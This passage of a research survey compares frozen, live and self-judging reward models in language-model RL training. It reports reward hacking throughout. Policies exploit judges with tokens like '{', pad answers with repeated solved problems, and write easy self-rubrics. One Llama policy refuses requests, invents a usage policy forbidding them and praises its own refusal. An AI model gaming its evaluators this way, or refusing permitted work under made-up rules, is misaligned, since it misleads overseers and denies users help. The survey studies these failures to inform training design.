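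The GPT-4o run shows that a judge can improve a policy that is already better than the judge at the task. Checking an integral is easier than finding one, because the judge only has to differentiate the answer. Making GPT-4o commit to its own solution before judging, as in Zhou's remedy, would probably have done harm, since its solution would have been wrong on more than half of the problems.

### An outside reward model in place of the self-judge

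*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes a small trial in which Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model about four times the policy's size, chose the answer pairs for the first round. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 25.47% to 24.63% after that round, whereas it rose to 27.85% when the model judged itself.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this was "perhaps due to its length bias". That is plausible, but readers can't check it because the paper gives neither the answer lengths nor the uncorrected win rate for this run. The comparison also favours the self-judge a little, because the 27.85% run also trained on grading pairs. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 26.93% in its first round, so the like-for-like difference is 2.3 points.

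One round with one reward model is weak evidence against separate judges in general. The same paper cites SPPO, which trained the same Llama model over several rounds with a reward model built on human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.77%, almost the same as the 39.44% after four rounds of meta-rewarding. With Mistral-7B, the outside reward model Skywork did clearly better than self-judging.

### Changing only the judge

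Several later experiments keep the policy, data and training method fixed and change the judge. Wang's study of maths problems is the most systematic. It measures how deeply a policy fools a judge by how much of the judge's remaining resistance disappears. If $f_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $f$ the rate later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

It is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and 1 if the judge accepts all of them. The table shows results for one policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, against seven frozen judges. AUC, measured before training, shows how well each judge separates correct answers from wrong ones.

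| Judge | AUC | Steps until $h$ reaches 0.3 | $h$ in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

A judge's accuracy is a better guide to how often it is fooled than whether it shares a family with the policy. Across all twelve combinations of judge and policy, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less often (rank correlation −0.69), although the uncertainty is wide. If a shared family were the main weakness, the Qwen policy should have fooled the Qwen judges most, but among the largest judges it fooled Qwen least.

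The setup closest to self-judging in the study used Qwen2.5-1.5B to grade a policy trained from the base version of the same model. The fooled fraction was 0.97. The same policy reached 0.98 against Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller judge from a newer generation. Both judges were poor at the task, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's close relationship to the policy made no visible difference.

Accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading, however. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, froze them, and used them to train Llama and Qwen policies on general instructions. When the judges scored without reasoning first, every policy ended up with high scores from its judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b.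 With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked later and higher but still fell. Penalizing the policies for moving away from their starting point didn't prevent this.

Policies trained against judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning showed the opposite curve, with gpt-oss-120b's scores for them rising to the end. Policies exploited a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly with the help of rubrics, even though it agreed with gpt-oss-120b better on a fixed test than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

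The rising scores also came partly from fooling the judge. In the 100 answers the team read, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. This fooled gpt-oss-120b even after the team rewrote the grading prompt to target the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A trick learned from a Qwen judge thus worked on two OpenAI models, which is a stronger case of transfer than in Zhou's audit, where wrong maths answers that fooled one judge also fooled another.

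### Judges that apply a rubric

The choice of judge can affect training even when every judge applies the same rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five outside judges. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded here by GPT-4o-mini, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with an answer key, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

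Most of the policies also became much wordier. These figures come from 1,000 HealthBench prompts with answers cut off at about 4,000 characters:

| Judge in training | Score | Average length (characters) | Answers reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
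| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

The cut-off probably explains much of the low score with gpt-oss-120b, since all five policies scored at least 0.296 on the full benchmark with a higher limit. With a length penalty (last row), the policy scored slightly higher with answers less than half as long, so most of the extra text had not improved the score. Using judges that shared no weights with the policy did not stop answers from getting longer.

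Two other studies found that the choice of judge hardly mattered. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet, using the same rubrics, and the trained policies were about equally good. The policy trained with Sonnet again wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often. *DRT* (2026), which studied reasoning about images and video, repeated a 200-step run with judges of different sizes and families and got nearly the same final accuracy. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash regraded answers from three points in training, their rewards correlated with the Qwen judge's at about 0.94 at each point.

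These results may differ from the failures because the judges had more definite things to check, such as rubric items or reasoning steps. Training length could also matter. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the policies' scores began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a 200-step run might end before a policy finds a comparable trick.

### Which errors a policy finds

A judge's errors affect training only if the policy produces answers that trigger them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. If the policy writes $N$ answers per step, uses a trick in a share $p$ of them, and the judge accepts the trick with probability $f$, then

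$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

is the number of times per step that training rewards the trick. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with seven frozen judges. These judges could see the correct answer, but some still accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a solution. The policy almost never wrote such tricks on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted 14 kinds in its earlier training data. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only accepted answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

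One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When the same three starting policies were trained against each judge, all three learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge and one learned to exploit the original.

This suggests a practical way to choose between a frozen copy and a different model. A developer could sample answers from the starting policy, have each candidate judge grade them, and compare how often each one accepts the policy's common mistakes. This requires someone to know which answers are wrong. The method also predicts only the first trick the policy learns, and in several runs a different trick with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. No one has shown that the method works for subtler faults, such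 as a wrong sum in a fluent solution.

### Preferences that pass through the scores

Using a judge from a different model family may prevent one effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a frozen copy of the model's starting version, with a system prompt or extra training that made it prefer a particular animal. It scored each list by how likely it would be to write the same list, and GRPO trained the policy on those scores.

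The policy's own preference shifted toward the animal its judge loved, although the judge wrote nothing that the policy could read. The researchers measured this shift against a matched run whose judge loved a different animal, and established it in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Such a judge also scored lists differently depending on its animal, but the lists it scored higher didn't move the policy's preference towards that animal.

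In the animal experiment, a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the policy's actual choices barely changed. But Kim and Choi report that when the judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the policy's answers shifted the same way. The judge scored answers by likelihood, so these results may not carry over to judges that write out a grade. Still, a system prompt was enough to give the judge its preference, so a frozen copy with an innocuous-looking grading prompt could pass on preferences that the prompt doesn't mention.

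### Frozen against live scoring

In the most direct comparison of a frozen and a live scorer, training stayed stable only with the live one. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen models on maths and rewarded self-certainty, a measure of how sure a model is of each next token. The fixed starting model computed the reward in one run, and the current policy computed it in the other. After about 100 updates against the fixed scorer, the policy learned to append a problem it had already solved to its answers. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

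The trick works because self-certainty is an average over tokens, and predictable text raises the average. Such text should also raise the score when the judge is live, and the paper doesn't establish why the live run avoided the problem. Rahman and colleagues' later runs with self-certainty all collapsed, so the live run's stability may not be typical. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that a frozen judge is always safer, since the policy can keep searching for the weaknesses of a judge that never changes.

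Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits the policy, and one of their experiments gives this some support. When they froze the judge, their three-model system kept pace with the full version at first, then fell behind. They plotted each run only up to its best checkpoint, so the curves don't show whether the frozen version later got worse or just stopped improving.

Freezing the judge therefore stops it from drifting and from being trained on its own grades, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. Using a judge from another model family reduces this exploitation only if that judge makes fewer errors on the kind of text the policy tends to write.

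None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shared weights on a judge that reads and grades answers. Wang's judges and those used by Liu, Yu and colleagues were all frozen, and Chu and colleagues' judge had its own weights whether or not it was updating. The self-certainty experiment varied whether the weights were shared, but its reward didn't depend on grading the answer. A clean test would start two runs from the same model, with the same data and grading prompt. The judge would use the policy's current weights in one run and keep the starting weights in the other, and the researchers would check both runs against hidden correct answers.

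## Training with a judge that changes along with the policy

If the judge is frozen, nothing in the training corrects its errors once the policy starts to exploit them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, call this "competence mismatch", because the policy keeps improving while the judge doesn't. They conclude that the judge should keep learning too.

A live judge changes whenever the policy does, but a separate judge needs its own training data, and someone has to decide where the labels come from.

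### A frozen and a live grader on the same task

Ye and colleagues came closest to a clean comparison between a fixed judge and one that changes with the policy. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using the same physician-written rubrics and GRPO settings in each run. In one run a frozen copy of the starting model graded the answers, and in two others the current policy did. GPT-4.1 then scored each trained model on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 harder conversations.

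| Grader during training | Grading temperature | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy | 0.6 | 0.446 |
| Live | 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Live | 1.0 | 0.500 |

The temperature sets how random the grader's sampling is, so the fair comparison is 0.446 with the frozen grader against 0.486 with the live one, a difference of four points. But training with the frozen grader produced almost nine-tenths of the live grader's improvement over the untrained model, so the frozen grader had barely become outdated on this task.

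The four-point lead may also be partly noise. Raising the temperature added another 1.4 points, although temperature barely affected how accurately the untrained model graded. Ye and colleagues give only one score per setting, so it is hard to know how much of the lead would remain in a repeat run.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the live grader improves along with the policy. They measured grading by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here reflects agreement with physicians on whether an answer meets a criterion. The untrained model scored 0.670 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Training against the frozen copy raised the policy's own grading score to 0.675, which gave them the idea of letting the policy grade itself. In the live run, grading accuracy moved with the length of the model's responses, and they describe a "virtuous cycle" of longer responses, better grading and better rewards.

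The live grader at least didn't get worse, which is the main worry when a judge isn't being trained to judge. But the test used a fixed set of answers labelled by physicians, so it can't show whether the grader had started to overrate the policy's latest answers. The grader was already lenient before training, when Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288, about twice what GPT-4.1 gave them.

Length could also explain some of the lead. The live run reached the limit on response length sooner, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each of a dozen criteria. Scores kept rising after that point, so length can't be the only cause. The answers became more complete and took more account of context, but they became less concise, clear and readable.

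The rubrics probably helped a lot to keep the live grader accurate, because its task was only to check whether an answer met each criterion a physician had written, not to determine what a good medical answer is. When Ye and colleagues used synthetic training data instead, self-grading still helped, but the result was worse than with the frozen grader and expert data. Good rubrics seem to have mattered more here than a live grader.

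Adding 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts as grading exercises raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, but lowered the larger model's score. In the experiments with those exercises, Qwen3-8B's training broke down after about 600 steps, and the model produced repetitive text.

Live grading needed 32 GPUs instead of 64 and cut the time per training step by 25% to 35%.

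### One model trained to answer and to grade

Lu and colleagues also use a live judge, but they train it to judge. Their method, URPO, mixes three kinds of task in the same training batches:

- For maths and programming problems, a program checks the model's answer.
- For ranking tasks, the model scores several existing answers to a question and earns a reward for putting them in the recorded order.
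- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, reads them all in one prompt and scores them. Those scores become the rewards.

The reward for a ranking task is Kendall's $\tau$ between the model's scores and the recorded order, with tied pairs counted as zero. CREAM uses the same measure to compare successive models. If the recorded order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 9 and 3, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so $\tau$ is 1/3. If the model gives all three full marks, every pair is tied and the reward is zero, whereas generous grading received the maximum reward in Africa and Ting's experiment.

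The recorded rankings come from five public datasets and reflect the preferences of both people and AI models. Lu and colleagues argue that without such an outside reference, a model may learn to exploit its own reward. They leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model gets some practice at judging before its scores count.

They compared URPO with GRPO under a separate frozen judge that had learned from preference data and also wrote out its scores.

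| Starting model | AlpacaEval, frozen judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths average, frozen judge | Maths average, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO did better on open-ended instructions every time, but the judge wasn't the only difference. URPO also trained the policy itself on the ranking data, which the other policies never saw. Qwen2.5-7B's three-point gain in maths suggests that this extra training matters, because answer keys supplied the maths rewards in both runs, so better self-grading can't have raised those rewards directly. The comparison also doesn't report answer lengths, and GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval answers.

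The ranking labels made the model a good judge, and there is no sign that self-rewarding did. Lu and colleagues report a RewardBench score of 85.15, above the dedicated judge's 83.55, but that score belongs to a version trained on ranking and reasoning tasks without any open-ended instructions, so it had never rewarded itself. A version trained on reasoning tasks and self-rewarded instructions, but no rankings, scored 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22.

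The starting model also has to be good enough. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B became unstable and collapsed, so the team switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

### A separate judge that learns from an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case in which a frozen judge failed and an updated one did not. The judge is a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given a maths question and the correct answer, it scores the policy's answer between 0 and 1. The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

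With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy improved until about step 120. The reward then jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on a maths test dropped. Average accuracy over five tests fell from about 55% before training to 29% at the end. (The paper gives an average of 38.91%, but its five listed scores average 29.17%.) The policy was getting high rewards for wrong answers, even though the judge was given the correct answer and was right 89% of the time on a standard test.

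When Hong and colleagues updated the judge at every step, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.0%. The Llama policy's accuracy also fell with the frozen judge, from 38.5% to 24.8%, and rose to 42.7% with the updated one.

Each update needs a correct answer $o^+$ and a wrong one $o^-$ to the same question $q$. The correct one is an answer the policy has just written, which a rule-based program called Math-Verify has matched to the answer key $a$. To get the wrong one, another language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong result, and the program checks that it really is wrong. The judge $R$ then trains to score the two further apart:

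$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(R(q,a,o^+) - R(q,a,o^-)\big)$$

The program suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. It accepted only 63% of the correct answers, mostly because it can't parse unusual formats, but when it misses one, the judge just learns from a different answer.

Hong and colleagues don't isolate why the updates work. One plausible reason is that the two solutions in a pair share the policy's current style but reach different results. If the policy has learned a habit that raises the judge's scores, both solutions will often contain it, so the judge learns to ignore it. The judge's accuracy on the standard test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so the updates must have corrected something specific to the policy's latest answers that a fixed test doesn't measure.

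The method needs an answer key, which a developer could instead use directly to reward the policy. Rewarding the Qwen policy with the program's verdicts gave 57.5%, only half a point less than the updated judge. Correct labels on fresh answers can evidently protect a judge from exploitation. But developers most need a judge for tasks without clear criteria for correctness, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't extend easily to those tasks.

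### Critics that go stale

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for staleness in a critic that gives advice instead of scores. Their system, ECHO, trains agents on simulated online shopping, household chores, science experiments and web research. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each one. The critic has its own weights but starts from the same model as the policy, and both train after every round.

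An environment or outside reward model scores each attempt. If the score was $s_0$ before the advice and $s_r$ after it, the critic's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}$$

with $\eta = 0.1$. Advice that raises a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while advice that raises one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The critic therefore still has a reason to look for small faults once the policy is doing well. Plausible advice that doesn't help earns nothing.

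| Average over four tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| Frozen critic | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| Updated critic | 77.9 | 79.0 |

(These averages come from the individual task scores. For Qwen3-4B they put the cost of freezing the critic at 8.3 points, where the paper gives 9.25.)

On average, the policies did slightly worse with a frozen critic than with none. The drop was largest in the science simulation, where both policies scored about ten points lower. Li, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the policy follows advice that no longer fits its mistakes.

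To check whether the mistakes change, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe why attempts failed early, midway and late in training. The descriptions formed different clusters at different stages, most clearly in shopping and web research. In shopping, the policy trained with the frozen critic did well at first and then improved more slowly, as expected if a frozen critic becomes stale.

But a critic frozen from the start also never learned to give useful advice. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the critic becoming outdated as the policy changes with the effect of never training it for the role. Training the critic for a while and then freezing it would separate the two.

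ECHO also takes its scores from outside the loop, and Li, Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased reward would mislead both models. Writing tasks have no environment to supply a score. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways for a language model to reward the critic instead. The judge can rate the critique on its own, compare the drafts before and after revision without seeing the critique, or rate the critique and the revision together. Hiding the critique seems sensible, since Pan and colleagues' essay judge overrated revisions when it could see the advice it had given.

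### Updating the rubric while the judge stays frozen

Another option is to keep the judge's weights fixed and change its instructions. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each one. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge applied the rubrics. Training alternated between 50 steps on answers and 50 steps on rubrics.

A rubric is useful if it helps the judge to tell a better answer $a^+$ from a worse one $a^-$. Its reward is

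$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(a^+) - J(a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F$$

where $J$ is the judge's score under that rubric and $F$ is 1 if the judge can read the rubric's format and 0 otherwise. A trivial criterion that both answers meet adds nothing to the difference.

The team used no outside labels to decide which answer was better. They built the pairs from three assumptions:

- The policy's current answer is better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier.
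- An answer to the real question is better than an answer to a question that the model guessed from someone reading only the first answer's text.
- An answer written with the rubric in view is better than one written without it.

The assumption that the policy's recent answers are better than its old ones is risky. If the policy has started to exploit the judge, its recent answers will contain more of the exploit, and the rubric writer will earn rewards for criteria that favour the exploit.

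There's little sign that this happened on a large scale. Over twelve benchmarks, many of them with answer keys, the policy averaged 69.3% with rubrics from the trained writer. It averaged 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 59.7% with a Skywork reward model that was excellent on standard judge tests. It averaged 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B, so training the rubric writer added only 1.8 points.

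The rubric writer sees only the question, so no answer can influence its criteria. After training, the writer often put expected intermediate values into the rubric, so the small judge mostly just had to check answers against them. This is close to the remedy Zhou had suggested for open-ended tasks, which was to commit to a rubric in advance. This method presumably has the same weakness as committing to a solution, because a wrong value in the rubric would penalise correct answers.

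Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, reran the fixed 50-step schedule and found that it works less well later in training. Up to step 800, every answer in the group received the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups, which gives GRPO no training signal from those groups. By step 1,000, the share had risen to 44%. The policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0% over the last 500 steps.

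Identical rewards within a group can mean that the answers are all alike or that the rubric fails to distinguish between different answers. RACE separates these cases by measuring how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. It drops both kinds of group from the update, but if the answers differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training the rubric writer. Training switches to rubric writing once too many groups have uniformly high scores, and returns to answering when the rubrics stop improving.

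For each saved pair, the reward for a new rubric depends on the score difference it produces, $m$, and the difference under the old rubric, $m_{\text{old}}$:

$$R = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

If the old rubric gave two answers 0.81 and 0.80, a new rubric that separates them by 0.04 in the same direction earns a reward of 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. But a difference of 0.01 is very weak evidence of which answer is better, and when the old scores tie exactly, a fixed rule picks the "better" answer. The rubric writer can therefore earn nearly full reward for exaggerating an arbitrary preference.

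RACE did better than the fixed schedule, averaging 73.0% against 71.3% on eight benchmarks. Its rubrics also helped the frozen judge reach the right verdict more often on RewardBench 2, at 49.2% against 46.0%. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed around 24.5%. Much of the gain may come from leaving out the uninformative groups, because the average fell to 70.8% when they were put back into the policy's training.

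*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy more control over the standard it is judged by. The policy writes a rubric and then an answer in one output, and a separate verifier checks the answer against both that rubric and one from a dataset. Because the update covers the rubric's text, the policy can raise its reward by writing criteria that are easy to meet. This is similar to the problem with rewarding a model for the grade it gives itself.

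Yu and colleagues saw the risk and added a reward based on the number of criteria, which peaks at ten and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This stops the policy from writing just one trivial criterion, but the policy could still write ten trivial ones. On three instruction-following benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 3.87 points higher than one trained only on the dataset's rubrics. Using only self-written rubrics for the reward worked at least as well as using only the dataset's. However, the best results came after about 90 steps of reinforcement learning, which may be too early for a policy to learn how much easy criteria raise its reward.

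### Self-critique in Kimi K2

These experiments used small or medium-sized models. The best-documented use of self-judging in a much larger model is in Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2025. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

For maths and programming tasks, K2's reward came from a program that could check its answers. For tasks such as writing a research report, Kimi describes the model as its own critic. The model first learned to judge from preference data, then compared pairs of its own answers against a set of rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the critic with the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks, so that it would stay accurate as the policy changed.

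This ties the critic to facts on some tasks in the hope that it will also judge better on the rest. Lu and colleagues found modest support for this, as their model judged slightly better after training on reasoning problems and rankings than the dedicated judge did after training on rankings alone. But learning to check a proof may not make a model better at judging tone or usefulness, and K2's developers published no test of how far the skill transfers.

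K2's developers also wrote rules against known tricks, barring answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good. They also checked for false claims of having followed an instruction and penalized answers that exceeded a length limit. As a side effect, the rules discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the developers warned that K2 might sound too certain on questions without a clear answer.

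On 17 July 2025, the resulting model, K2, ranked fifth overall and first among open models in a public chatbot ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Human votes are better evidence than another language model's approval, but they reflect everything that went into K2. Without a matching run that used a frozen critic, nobody outside the company can tell how much updating the critic helped.

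Public evidence from 2026 doesn't fill this gap. The developers didn't say whether the policy was its own judge in the large Qwen run with the self-praising predictions.

### Where the corrections come from

| System | Weights shared with the policy? | Judge updated? | Outside anchor | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, HealthBench | Yes | Yes, without grading data in the main runs | Physicians' rubrics | 0.486 and 0.500, against 0.446 with a frozen copy; longer, less readable answers |
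| Lu and colleagues, URPO | Yes | Yes, on ranking tasks | Recorded rankings and answer keys | 2 to 5 points above a frozen judge on AlpacaEval |
| Hong and colleagues, Cooper | No | Yes | Answer key | 58.0% accuracy; the policy exploited the frozen version |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues, ECHO | No, but same starting model | Yes, as a critic | Scores from the environment or a reward model | 5 to 7 points above training without a critic |
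| Li, Xin and colleagues, EvoLM | Rubric writer only | Rubrics only | No outside labels | 69.3%, against 66.7% with GPT-4.1's rubrics |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues, RACE | Rubric writer only | Rubrics only | No outside labels | 73.0%, against 71.3% with a fixed schedule |
| Yu and colleagues, Think-with-Rubrics | Rubric writer only | Rubrics only | Rubrics from a dataset | 3.9 points above training on the dataset's rubrics alone |
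| Kimi, K2 | Described as the same model | Yes, on checkable tasks | Program checks, preference data and written rules | Popular with users; no comparison with a frozen critic |

All five systems that updated the judge or critic got criteria, rankings, answers or scores from people, programs or other models. EvoLM and RACE used no outside labels, but the model that applied their rubrics never changed. The meta-judge runs, in which scores rose for unchanged answers, come closest to a judge that changes during training and also writes its own training labels.

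Whether the judge shares weights with the policy seems to matter less than whether it has reliable labels to learn from. URPO shares weights and Cooper doesn't, but both had reliable labels and both did better than training with a frozen judge. With a frozen judge, training collapsed in Cooper's experiments, while in URPO's it still slightly improved Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score, from 41.61 to 42.24. How urgently a judge needs updating seems to depend on how soon the policy finds a way to fool it, which none of these teams could have known in advance.
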